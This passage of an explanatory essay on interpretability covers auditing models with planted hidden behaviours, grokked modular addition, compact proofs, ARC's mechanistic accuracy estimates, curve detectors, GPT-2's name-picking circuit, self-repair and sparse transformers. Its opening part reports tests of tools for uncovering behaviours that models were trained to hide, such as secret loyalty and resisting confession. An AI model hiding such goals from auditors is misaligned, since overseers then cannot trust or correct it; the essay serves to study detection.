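| Generating the user's next message, with a helper | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with a helper | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without a helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditor | 30.9% |
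| Pushing the model's activity towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need access only to the model's inputs and outputs. Interpretability tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest targets, which were models trained on documents and given the weaker training against confession. On harder targets, tools that had helped often made results worse. Sparse autoencoders helped little on any kind of model, in line with disappointing results elsewhere.

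The models' activations may still have contained the information. Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when tested alone, but the agent used them too little, couldn't separate signal from noise or failed to turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A stronger investigator might do better with the same tools. The planted habits may also differ from those that arise in ordinary training. Naming a hidden behaviour doesn't explain its mechanism, though it may be enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether a model is secretly loyal to a government.

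### Testing an explanation when nobody knows the answer

Most models of practical interest have no program or planted secret to check a method's findings against. *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) suggests trusting a method in such cases if further experiments confirm the understanding it produces. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021), written partly in response to Lazebnik and to Jonas and Kording's work, offers a more exact standard, under which a description of a system is faithful if it lets people predict the smallest changes that would switch the system from its present behaviour to another they want.

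The map of jammed transistors fails this test. It shows which transistors will stop Donkey Kong, but not what to change to make the chip subtract when it should add. The tuning curves also fail, because changing the tuned transistors would not adjust the brightness in any way the curves predict. Jeffress's account of the owl does much better, because it predicts that delaying the signal from one ear by 50 microseconds should shift the apparent position of a sound, and in which direction.

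Even a successful intervention doesn't prove that researchers have found the model's own features, because the handicapped autoencoders matched the ordinary ones at making precise changes to a model's behaviour. Researchers also need to show that their explanation predicts the effects of a change better than a random substitute does. Of the methods in these tests, the ones that started from a specific hypothesis and tried to disprove it come closest to meeting that standard. Lesion maps, tuning curves and average scores for feature descriptions can suggest a hypothesis, but without a further test, researchers can mistake a plausible story for an explanation.

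## Complete explanations of very small models

Some researchers test whether they can completely explain a trained model by training one on a task so simple that they can hope to account for everything it does. They have had some success, even with a network of more than 200,000 weights, but they have not yet fully explained a different network with only 432.

### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to do addition modulo 113, in which counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. There are 12,769 pairs of numbers to add, and the network saw 30% of them in training. It quickly memorised those pairs but learned to add the rest only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delay known as grokking.

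Nanda and colleagues found that the network had learned to add angles:

1. It places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock with 113 hours. One hour is about 3.19 degrees, so 100 is at 318.6 degrees and 20 is at 63.7 degrees. The network represents each angle by its sine and cosine.
2. The attention and MLP blocks combine these using the standard formulas for the sine and cosine of a sum. The two angles add up to 382.3 degrees, which is the same position as 22.3 degrees.
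3. The network scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The number 7 is at 22.3 degrees, so it gets the highest possible score, 1.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that one circle would be imprecise because nearby answers also score highly. Here 6 and 8 would each score 0.998. The network therefore uses five circles, on which each hour spans an angle 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 times as large. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and its neighbours about −2.

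Nanda and colleagues tested this account by ablation. Removing the five circles reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all other components of the same kind slightly improved it. They also replaced the network's output with a weighted sum of five cosines. The sum reproduced 95% of the variation in the output and did better than the network on pairs outside the training data.

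Zhong and colleagues later named the method above the "clock" and found that some networks solve the same task with a "pizza" method instead, which *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) sets out in formulas. Pizza networks add the two points as arrows from the centre of the circle. Because the arrows are equally long, their sum points halfway between them and gets shorter as they move apart. The strength of a pizza network's answer should therefore depend on how far apart the two numbers are, which gives researchers a way to distinguish the two methods.

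A good fit isn't enough to show whether a model uses the clock method or the pizza method. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) compared artificial outputs of both methods and found that the formula for either one explained 81% of the variation in the other. Someone who checked only how well the clock formula fitted could therefore mistake a model that uses the pizza method for one that uses a noisy version of the clock method.

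Researchers can also miss a simple method because they describe the network in the wrong terms. Networks trained on modular multiplication had seemed to use every possible frequency, with no clear pattern. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, found that this apparent disorder came from the order in which researchers had listed the numbers. A pattern appears once the numbers are relabelled so that multiplication becomes addition. Modulo 7, for example, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3. Since 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³, we can multiply them by adding the exponents, which gives 3⁵, or 5.

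Much larger models may do something similar. According to *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), Feucht and colleagues found that the language model Llama-3.1-8B uses the same mechanism for ordinary sums and for questions such as which month comes six months after August. This finding explains only one of the model's many abilities.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

An explanation that fits 95% of the variation in a network's output doesn't show whether the other 5% matters. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proposed a stricter test. They used explanations to prove that a model is correct on at least a certain share of all possible inputs. A better explanation should allow a shorter proof, a higher guaranteed accuracy or both.

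Researchers trained 151 small transformers, each with about 8,300 weights, to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The models do this by attending more to larger numbers and copying whatever they attend to. Each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, so 41 gets hundreds of thousands of times as much as 30.

The longest proof requires no understanding of the model. A computer runs the model on all 16.8 million possible inputs, which takes about 140 trillion operations, and finds that it is right 99.92% of the time on average. A shorter proof uses the way attention mixes its inputs. To show that the model is right about the sequence 10, 25, 60, 40, the proof only has to check simpler sequences that combine 60 and 40 with only 10s or only 25s. This takes about four million times fewer operations and still guarantees an accuracy of at least 95.3%.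 Proofs that use the whole explanation are about 16 times shorter still, but they guarantee an accuracy of only about 70% at best.

The guarantee drops because anyone writing a proof has to assume the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. Suppose it leaves out 10,000 small errors, each of which adds or subtracts 1. In the worst case, they add up to 10,000. If they are unrelated, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 100. When Gross and colleagues approximated several parts of the model separately, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't accumulate.

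These proofs are still useful for comparing explanations, since more faithful explanations gave better guarantees for proofs of the same kind. But the guarantee also depends on the skill of the person writing the proof. Without one algebraic trick, a guarantee of 70% fell to 35%, although the model and the explanation were the same.

The Alignment Research Center funded this work, and its *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes it favourably but argues that such proofs will never be practical for large networks. It proposes assuming that the unexplained parts are unrelated until someone finds a connection. People reason the same way when they expect a tenth of the digits of π to be zeros, although nobody has proved it. For the models that pick the largest number, this approach gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the shorter proofs did.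 However, an estimate can be wrong if researchers have missed a pattern.

### Estimating accuracy without samples

The usual way to measure a model's accuracy is to run it on random inputs and count how often it is right. A mechanistic estimate of accuracy is instead deduced from the model's weights. The estimate can be crude. For example, someone who knows only that a model has to choose between ten positions could estimate its accuracy at 10%.

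If a network outputs 1 on 100 random inputs in a row, sampling suggests that it nearly always outputs 1. Someone making a mechanistic estimate can count those 100 cases, but can't assume anything about other inputs without finding a reason in the network's structure.

Such reasons are most valuable for rare events. In an example from the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling*, a catastrophe happens only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If researchers know from the network's structure that the conditions are independent, they can multiply the probabilities to get one in a billion billion. Estimating the three probabilities would take about 3 million samples, while observing the catastrophe would take about a billion billion.

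The centre conjectures that for any network, some mechanistic method given suitable advice about the network's structure is at least as accurate as sampling with the same amount of computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle. If the principle is right, whenever researchers can't match sampling, they have not yet explained something about the network or don't know how to use it.

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center's *AlgZoo* tested this idea on trained models with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The post argues that researchers have worked too little on fully understanding slightly complicated models, compared with partly understanding enormously complicated ones. If people are ever to fully understand a model with billions of weights, they will probably first need to find it easy to fully understand one with a few hundred.

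### A network with ten weights

The models the centre has studied longest are recurrent networks that read a sequence of numbers one at a time and have to identify which position holds the second-largest. The network keeps a short list of numbers, called the hidden state, with one entry for each neuron. At each step, a neuron calculates its new entry by multiplying the new number and each entry of the previous hidden state by a weight, adding the results, and replacing a negative total with zero. After the last step, the network calculates a score for each position from the hidden state, and the position with the highest score is its answer.

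The simplest of these networks that the centre describes in detail has two neurons and reads two numbers, so the second-largest number is just the smaller one. It has two weights for the new number, four for the previous hidden state and four for the scores, which makes ten. After studying the trained network, the centre's researchers wrote down a set of weights by hand that does the task perfectly:

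| | First neuron | Second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the new number | +1 | −1 |
| Weight on the first neuron's previous value | −1 | +1 |
| Weight on the second neuron's previous value | +1 | −1 |
| Weight in the first position's score | +1 | −1 |
| Weight in the second position's score | −1 | +1 |

With the inputs 3 and 1, the network works as follows:

1. It reads 3. The first neuron's total is 3. The second neuron's is −3, which becomes 0. The hidden state is (3, 0).
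2. It reads 1. The first neuron's total is −3 + 0 + 1 = −2, which becomes 0. The second neuron's is 3 − 0 − 1 = 2. The hidden state is (0, 2).
3. The first position's score is 0 − 2 = −2, and the second position's is −0 + 2 = 2. The network correctly answers that the smaller number is in the second position.

If the inputs are 1 and then 3, the hidden state is (1, 0) and then (2, 0). The scores are 2 and −2, so the network picks the first position. In general, the first position's score is the second number minus the first, and the second position's score is the negative of that. This rule is a global explanation of the handmade network because it covers every pair of numbers, including negative ones. Anyone can check it with a little algebra.

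The trained network uses nearly the same method but gets about 1 pair in 13,000 wrong. To work out why, the researchers first rescaled its neurons so that the weights on the new number became exactly +1 and −1, which doesn't change the network's answers. They could then divide all possible inputs into six cases, based on whether the first number is positive or negative and whether the first neuron, the second, or both are active after the second number.

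In each case, the difference between the two scores is a fixed multiple of the first number minus a fixed multiple of the second. When only one neuron is active, this difference always has the right sign, so the network makes no mistakes. When both are active, the network would be right every time only if the two multiples were equal. Training made them equal only to within about 1 part in 2,048, so the network can be wrong only when the two numbers are almost the same.

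We can calculate how often that happens by plotting each pair as a point, with the first number across and the second number up. The two numbers are equal along a line with a slope of 1. The network changes its answer along a line whose slope differs from this by about 1/2,048. Near 45 degrees, the angle of a line in radians changes half as fast as its slope, so the angle between the two lines is about 1/4,096 of a radian. The network is wrong about every point between them. These points form a sliver on each side of the centre, and the two slivers together cover 1/2,048 of a radian, out of the 2π radians in a full circle. The inputs come from a normal distribution that favours no direction, so the network is wrong on 1 in 2π × 2,048 inputs, or about 1 in 13,000.

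This figure is very close to the error rate the researchers measured. It took them a handful of calculations, whereas sampling would have taken tens of thousands of runs. They also know which pairs the network gets wrong and why, which they could not have learned from a count of errors.

### Counting surprises

An accurate estimate might still rest on a long list of unexplained facts, so the centre also uses surprise accounting, which measures how much an explanation leaves to coincidence. It counts surprise in bits, where one bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss. The total is the surprise in the explanation itself, from every fact that could have turned out differently, plus whatever is still surprising about the model's behaviour once we know the explanation.

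In an example from the Alignment Research Center, a circuit of logic gates has eight yes-or-no inputs and always outputs "yes". Without an explanation, each of the 256 possible inputs could have given either answer, so the surprise is 256 bits. The last gate is an "or" gate, which outputs "yes" for three of its four possible inputs. Stating this takes 1 bit and reduces the surprise to about 106 bits. The bottom half of the circuit is also the exact opposite of the top half, gate by gate. A statement or its opposite is always true, so the "or" gate must output "yes" and no surprise remains. It takes 23 bits to state all the facts this explanation needs.

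For the trained network with ten weights, the researchers counted:

- **14 bits** for the signs of the ten weights, and for whether each of the four weights on the previous hidden state is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- **4 bits** for which multiple is larger in each of the four cases with one active neuron
- **22 bits** for the two cases with both neurons active, where the multiples agree to within 1 part in 2,048 (11 bits each, because 2,048 is 2¹¹)

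That makes 40 bits, with almost no surprise left over. The Alignment Research Center considers an explanation complete if its total surprise is no greater than the number of bits of selection that went into finding the model's weights. It thinks 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, because training probably had to make those multiples nearly equal. This is a judgement, since nobody has measured the amount of selection. The only firm limit is that the selection can't exceed the size of the weights, which is 320 bits at 32 bits per weight.

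By this standard, a plain list completely explains a network that has memorised coin tosses, but not one that has learned to add.

### Why checking every case stops working

The researchers explained the smallest network partly by checking its six cases one at a time. This soon becomes impractical, because every extra number the network reads can split each case into several more. If each number after the first split every case into three, as in the smallest network, a sequence of ten numbers would have 2 × 3⁹ = 39,366 cases. At one bit per case, the explanation would contain 39,366 bits of surprise, nearly three times the 13,824 bits in 432 weights of 32 bits each. With more neurons, each number can create many more cases. If each number after the first split every case into ten, there would be 2 billion cases.

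The next network has four neurons and 32 weights. It takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. Even at this size, the researchers considered it too deep for a purely case-by-case explanation. They looked for approximate symmetries, which let them cover several cases with one calculation, and produced two estimates of the network's accuracy. These were roughly as efficient as sampling. The researchers think they "more-or-less" understand the network, though they are less sure than with the smaller one. They also used what they had learned to build a version by hand that is right 99.99% of the time.

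They have not managed this with the network of 432 weights, which reads ten numbers with 16 neurons. It is right 95.3% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. The researchers looked for neurons with a recognisable job, and found that neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. If the network reads 2, 5 and 3, these neurons do approximately the following:

| Number read | Neuron 2 | Neuron 4 | Sum |
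|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Neuron 2 holds the largest number before the latest one, and neuron 4 holds the amount by which the latest number exceeds it. Their sum is the largest number so far, or zero if every number has been negative.

Three more neurons use this result. Neuron 7 holds the difference between the largest number and the latest one. At the end of the example, this difference is 2. Neuron 6 makes the same comparison but leaves out the number just before the latest one, and neuron 1 leaves out the number before that. This is useful because when the largest number is left out, the largest one remaining is the second-largest overall. In the example, neuron 6 leaves out the 5. The largest remaining number is 3, which is also the latest, so the neuron's value is 0.

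The researchers extended this idea to a handmade network with 22 neurons, which makes the comparison with each of the ten numbers left out in turn. It is right 99% of the time. But they list three reasons why they still don't understand the trained network:

- They have explained five neurons whose connections are mostly close to zero. Most of the other 11 have many strong connections, so it is hard to study a few of them separately.
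- They can't match most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the handmade one.
- They treated weights that are close to 0 or 1 as if they were exactly 0 or 1. The errors from this matter more as they move on to more complicated neurons, and they have not accounted for them.

The handmade network is more accurate than the trained one, so it can't explain the trained network's mistakes. This is a problem for Soares's suggestion that researchers could show they understand a model by writing a program that does the same things, because the program may not be faithful to the model.

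Nanda and colleagues' network has over 500 times as many weights as this one, yet people can follow how it adds, so size alone doesn't explain why this network is so difficult. The larger network is probably easier to understand partly because it repeats one simple method on five circles, so a short description covers most of its neurons. Nanda and colleagues also worked to a different standard, since they didn't have to predict their network's accuracy from its weights more efficiently than sampling could.

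That standard is hard to meet even for a tiny model, because sampling takes so little computation. One run of the 432-weight network takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, so a thousand runs take about 3 million, and they typically estimate the true accuracy to within 0.7 percentage points. The centre has set an open challenge to find a mechanistic method that is as accurate for the same amount of computation. Because one estimate could be right by luck, it suggests adding random noise to the weights and testing the method on many altered versions of the network. It would consider success on most of its larger models, including this one, a major research breakthrough.

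### Attempts to explain the 432-weight network

Two readers described their attempts in the comments on *AlgZoo*. One found a formula for the activity of neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8, based on the largest and second-largest numbers so far and how long ago the largest appeared. The formula accounted for 99.2% of the variation, though only about 95% for some kinds of input. The reader had only partly worked out how the weights produce this pattern, and didn't know how the network tracks the position of the second-largest number.

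The other reader, Martin Keane, tried to explain the whole network. The network became 100% accurate when Keane replaced every number except the two largest with zero, which suggests that interference from the smaller numbers causes its mistakes. Removing almost any neuron made it much less accurate. Keane also found that the hidden state moves along a spiral as the network reads. The position on the spiral works a bit like the hand of a stopwatch, and the output weights convert it into a position in the sequence. An adjustment about a quarter as large helps the network tell whether the largest or second-largest number came first.

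Someone replied asking Keane to turn this account into an estimate of the network's accuracy, which would mean deducing the patterns from the weights instead of observing them. Keane then found that a single linear formula can replace the whole calculation after the second of the two large numbers, if we know which neurons are active at each step. Each pair of positions those numbers can occupy has its own formula, making 90 in all. This is progress towards an explanation, but Keane wasn't sure it met the request.

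No complete solution seems to have appeared since, from people or AI. Later in 2026, the Alignment Research Center's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* still described good estimates for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models". The contest offers prizes of at least $100,000 for better estimates on untrained networks, and entrants can use AI as much as they like. The centre says that AI models are rapidly getting better at problems like this, so the 432-weight network may soon be explained.

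### Networks that have not learned anything yet

The contest builds on a result from the May 2026 paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, in which Wu, Lecomte and colleagues studied networks with random weights, as they are before training begins. They estimate a network's average output without running it on any inputs. They describe all the possible inputs together by their averages, their spread and the relationships between them, and then calculate how each layer changes this description.

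The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* proves that, for a fixed number of layers and sufficiently high precision, the time its method takes relative to sampling is inversely proportional to the number of neurons in a layer. The proof covers a simplified kind of neuron, but the paper also tests the method on ordinary networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons. In some cases, the method matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic. It did especially well on rare events, sometimes estimating a probability to within 30% even when the event was 100 times too rare for sampling to detect with a similar amount of computation.

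This supports the idea that people can learn useful things about a network's behaviour from its weights alone. But a random network has no abilities to explain, and the method gets worse as networks get deeper. It also relies on the activity in each layer staying close to a bell curve, with only simple departures. Training can make particular complicated departures important, and the method would need a way to identify which ones to track. The centre hopes to update this information after every step of training, but expects that to be much harder than its work so far. Recurrent networks, such as the one with 432 weights, pose a further difficulty because they use the same weights at every step, which allows more complicated patterns to develop.

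Even if this programme succeeds, it may not produce explanations that people can read. The Alignment Research Center expects an explanation of a large network to be written in a formal language, possibly as large as the network, and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use it to calculate, for example, how likely the network is to do something catastrophic. The explanation would be global because it would cover everything the network does, and it would be useful for safety. But it would not confirm Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that people themselves can understand how models work.

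In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new executive director argues that trained networks differ from the systems mathematicians and physicists have explained only in how complicated they are. The director thinks good explanations of these networks very likely exist, but that finding one is more likely than not to be much harder than training the network was. The director gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

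## Circuits found in image models and small language models

The Alignment Research Center looks for complete explanations of very small models. Other researchers explain one part or one behaviour of a model that recognises photographs or writes text. Their explanations leave out most of the model but concern abilities that people might want to use.

### Curve detectors in an image model

InceptionV1, the image model with the disputed cat-and-car neuron, has ten neurons in an early layer that respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each responds most strongly to a different orientation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) used these neurons to argue that people can read meaningful algorithms from a network's weights.

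*Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) draws some of its evidence from methods that neuroscientists also use. Cammarata sorted more than 800 images by hand without knowing how strongly each one activated a particular neuron. Most of the images he labelled as curves turned out to activate it strongly. When the researchers rotated an image, one neuron gradually stopped firing and the next one started. The neuron Cammarata studied fires in only 11% of cases, though, and usually weakly. Clear and imperfect curves account for about 55% of its total activity, and the researchers attribute the rest to labelling mistakes and noisy images.

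Jonas and Kording's transistors also had tidy tuning curves, so this evidence wouldn't be enough by itself, but the researchers could also check the weights. The layer before the curve detectors contains cruder curve detectors, and a 5-by-5 grid of weights connects each crude detector to each later one. When the two respond most strongly to the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc across the grid. The later neuron therefore responds to short pieces of curve that run in the right direction at each point along the arc. Crude detectors for the opposite orientation have negative weights along the arc, so a curve that bends the wrong way makes the neuron less likely to fire.

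Olah then tested this account by building curve detectors from scratch, using a small Python program to fill in the weights of hundreds of neurons over five layers (*An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*). Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) found in *Curve Circuits* that the handmade neurons responded much like the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations.

The researchers also put the handmade neurons into InceptionV1. Switching off the natural curve detectors reduced the model's accuracy by 3.3%, and replacing them with the handmade ones recovered half of this loss. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, discusses the result in *Comments on OpenPhil’s Interpretability RFP*.

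Christiano thought this was the right kind of test. If researchers could replace part of a model without making it worse, he would consider that much stronger evidence than anything else then known about neural networks. But he had reservations about this result. The sample was small enough that some of the effect could be noise. Recovering half the loss may also be easier than it sounds, because switching a neuron off can do damage that has little to do with its function. Suppose later neurons normally receive a signal of about 5 from some part of the model. Setting the signal to 0 disrupts them, and a constant signal of 5 would repair much of the damage without detecting anything. Curve detectors might also be among the easiest neurons to replace.

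He thought the researchers could get a much cleaner result with more work. For example, their handmade circuit handled only greyscale, while the original also used colour. He also suggested replacing each neuron with any efficient function of the earlier neurons, because the aim is to show that people understand what the neuron does, and setting every weight by hand makes this unnecessarily hard.

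The account of the curve detectors was also incomplete. Olah and colleagues could not say what many of the smaller weights were for. The ten neurons did not cover all orientations evenly, and *Curve Detectors* suggests that neurons which respond to two orientations help fill the gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) later used sparse autoencoders to find curve detectors in these gaps. Nobody had noticed them by examining one neuron at a time. So researchers can describe ten neurons in detail and still miss part of what the model does with curves.

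The work was also slow. Cammarata and colleagues expected to spend a week on the curve detectors but spent months, though they say they understood the basics at first glance. By 2020 Olah's team understood about 3,000 of InceptionV1's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well, but Olah still said nobody understood any non-trivial neural network. In an interview the following year, 80,000 Hours' *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks*, he said the largest circuit his team had carefully understood had about 50,000 weights. The largest language models at the time had hundreds of billions of weights.

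### Patterns that repeat

Researchers could save a lot of this work if circuits kept reusing the same patterns. Olah and colleagues borrowed the term "motif" from systems biology for such patterns, and *Zoom In* describes three of them:

- **Equivariance.** The network has several copies of one feature that differ only in, say, orientation, size or colour. The weights that connect them change in the same way.
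- **Unioning over cases.** The network handles several cases separately and then combines them. InceptionV1 detects dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right in two mirrored pathways that inhibit each other. Later neurons respond to either.
- **Superposition.** One layer of InceptionV1 has a neuron that detects cars, with wheels at the bottom and windows at the top. The next layer spreads this feature over several neurons that mostly detect dogs.

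Equivariance is the clearest example of how a motif can shorten an explanation. If ten early curve detectors feed ten later ones, there are 100 pairs, each with its own grid of weights. But if pairs with the same angle between their detectors have the same grid, except for rotation, a researcher has to understand only ten grids. Olah told 80,000 Hours that motifs can sometimes make a network ten times simpler to understand.

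Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, tested this idea by training a new model in which they forced half the neurons to come in sets of 16 rotated copies. They predicted that if InceptionV1's curve detectors were rotated copies of one feature, the new model would learn a similar set, and it did. It also learned counterparts of several other families, including neurons that detect the boundaries of objects. The model classified images very poorly because nobody had tuned it, but the experiment still tested a prediction that could have failed.

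This motif has limits too. Finding each family can take a lot of work, and the copies may differ slightly, so treating them as identical can hide exceptions. Rotated copies are common in the early layers but less prominent in the middle ones, where mirrored pairs are more common.

These motifs are also less well defined than Alon's. Alon's group could count wiring patterns in *E. coli* because most pairs of genes are not linked. In an ordinary neural network, nearly every neuron connects to every neuron in the next layer, so the wiring diagram contains hardly any information. The patterns are in the sizes of the weights, and Olah and colleagues found them by inspection, not by comparing the network with shuffled versions. The example of superposition may also need another look, because *Zoom In* states firmly that the cat-and-car neuron is not responding to something cats and cars have in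 common, and Cammarata now believes that it is.

Language models have been harder to simplify in this way. Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, argues that superposition hides similar structure in them, though he mentions neurons that respond to a particular word in a particular language, which could form a simple family. If neurons have less superposition than he thought, such families may be easier to find.

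### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to explain how a language model does a complete task, from the words it reads to the word it predicts. They studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with about 124 million weights. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". The researchers generated sentences of this kind from 15 templates, and the model scored the right name higher than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

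Each attention block in GPT-2 small has 12 heads. A head decides which earlier words to read from and what to copy from them. To find the heads that matter for this task, Wang and colleagues ran the model on a sentence but replaced what one head passed on with what it would have passed on if the sentence had contained three unrelated names. If the model's preference for "Mary" fell a lot, the head was important. They started with the heads that affect the output directly, then looked for the heads that affect those, and so on back through the model. In the sentence about Mary and John, the main steps are:

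1. At the second "John", some heads look back to the first "John" and record that the name has occurred before, and where. Others reach the same conclusion by a longer route. They look at "and John went" and use the fact that an earlier head has marked "went" as the word after "John".
2. At the final "to", four heads read this record and pass on a signal to ignore "John".
3. Three heads called name movers, also at the final "to", look at the names in the sentence. Because of the signal, they mostly read from "Mary", and they copy that name to the output.

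The signal in step 2 mostly identifies the position of the first "John", not the name itself, so the heads use something like a pointer. A programmer might also have used a pointer, but nobody specified one here. Two other heads counteract the name movers by making "Mary" less likely. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

The full circuit has 26 heads of seven types, each active only at certain words. To test it, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over sentences with the same template and three random names. This removes information about who is who but keeps the grammar. With only the circuit intact, the model kept 87% of its preference for the right name.

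Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the right name by ruling out the one that appears twice, it should make more errors when both names appear twice. To test this, they added a sentence about Mary having a good day between one that sends John and Mary to the store and one in which John hands over some milk. The model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence was about John. They acknowledge that someone could have thought of this test without knowing about the circuit.

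This explanation leaves out much of the model. The researchers left all the MLP blocks running and did not study what they contribute. Removing any one MLP block after the first made little difference, but removing all of those later blocks left the model unable to do the task. The researchers also don't know why the four heads that pass on the signal read it from the second "John".

### Why backup heads weaken the test

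Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, expecting the circuit to fail. The model's preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. They added the eight most influential of these backup heads to the circuit. Four resemble name movers even in the intact model, but the other four normally do something different, including one that seems to track and copy the subjects of clauses.

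This is a serious problem for ablation. Suppose a head contributes 3 points to the model's preference for "Mary", and when researchers remove it, another head starts to contribute 2.5. They measure a drop of only 0.5 and conclude that the first head hardly matters. They may also conclude that the backup head is useless, since removing it changes nothing while the first head is there. The biologists in Lazebnik's story would have had the same problem with a radio that could switch between its two aerials by itself.

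There are too many combinations of heads to test removing each one. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 10,296 pairs and over 487,000 groups of three. Wang and colleagues instead set a stricter standard, which they call completeness. If researchers remove the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, the performance of both should drop by about the same amount. If the model contains a backup that the circuit lacks, the circuit will fail while the model still performs the task.

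Their circuit passed the completeness test when they removed heads at random or one type at a time, but failed when they searched for the groups of heads whose removal produced the largest difference between the circuit and the full model. For the worst group, that difference was 87% of the model's original preference. The faithfulness score had provided little evidence of this problem. A simpler circuit without the backup heads scored about as well, although its incompleteness was easier to show.

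Self-repair turned out to be common. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that when one attention layer was removed while a model was recalling a fact, another layer's effect increased. This also happens in models trained without dropout, a training method that switches off parts at random. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout was the reason models learn self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for single heads in Pythia-1B over a million words or parts of words. Many heads in the later layers had backups, but these seldom made up for the whole loss.

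*Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) treats self-repair, in which other parts of a model take over the work of a damaged part, as a source of information. Researchers remove the main circuit, see which previously unimportant parts now matter, and add those to the explanation. On this view, a good explanation has to cover how the model compensates for damage as well as how it works when intact.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that when a model seems to repair itself after researchers remove a part, a remaining part is often just following its usual rule. Suppose one part adds 4 points to the right answer, and a later part always subtracts a quarter of whatever the earlier one adds. Together they contribute 3 points. When researchers remove the earlier part, the later one subtracts nothing, so the total falls by 3 instead of 4. The later part has followed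 the same rule as before, though it appears to have repaired 1 point of damage. Ahmad and colleagues found that 68 of the 81 later parts they tested, across four language models, followed a straight-line rule of this kind.

If they are right, self-repair is less mysterious than it seemed, because researchers can measure each part's rule once and use it to correct later ablations. But they tested only one kind of task, in which the model judges whether a statement is true. A backup head that starts reading from a different name might not follow such a simple rule. One commenter on OpenAI researcher Leo Gao's essay *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* cites self-repair and heads that work against the right answer as reasons for becoming less hopeful about reliable explanations.

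### Models with very few connections

Wang and colleagues had to pick a circuit out of a model in which almost everything connects to everything else. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI instead trained models to have very few connections. After each training step, they kept the largest weights and set the rest to zero. The share they kept fell gradually from all the weights at the start of training to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

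Limiting the number of connections changes what a model learns. An ordinary model can spread a concept over 50 neurons with no disadvantage, because the connections are there anyway. A sparse model has few connections, so training favors putting each concept in one place and connecting it only to the parts that use it.

The researchers trained the models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one task, the model has to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts that could do it while every other part stayed fixed at its average value. The circuit for quotation marks has 12 parts and nine connections, and it works in two steps:

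1. In the first MLP block, one neuron becomes active for any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the quotation mark and copies the value of the second. If the value is positive, the model predicts a double mark. If it is negative, the model predicts a single one.

The main components of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses only nine of them. Some of the circuit's parts have the same meaning throughout the training data, but others also do unrelated things elsewhere. So even this circuit explains only what its parts do for this task.

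Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one square bracket or two. It averages the number of opening brackets over all the text so far and checks whether the result is above a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. A list inside another list has two opening brackets, so after ten symbols the average is 0.2, and the model correctly closes both. After 40 symbols the average is only 0.05, so we would expect the model to close just one, which is wrong. Gao and colleagues found that the model does make this mistake on long lists. They could also make it close two brackets when one was correct by putting an extra opening bracket in a comment before the list. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake on long lists, which suggests that they use a similar method.

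### How much smaller the circuits are, and how faithful

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse model with an ordinary one that predicted code about equally well. The sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller on average. This supports the argument that models are opaque partly because of how engineers build them, since two models can perform about equally well but differ greatly in how easy they are to analyze.

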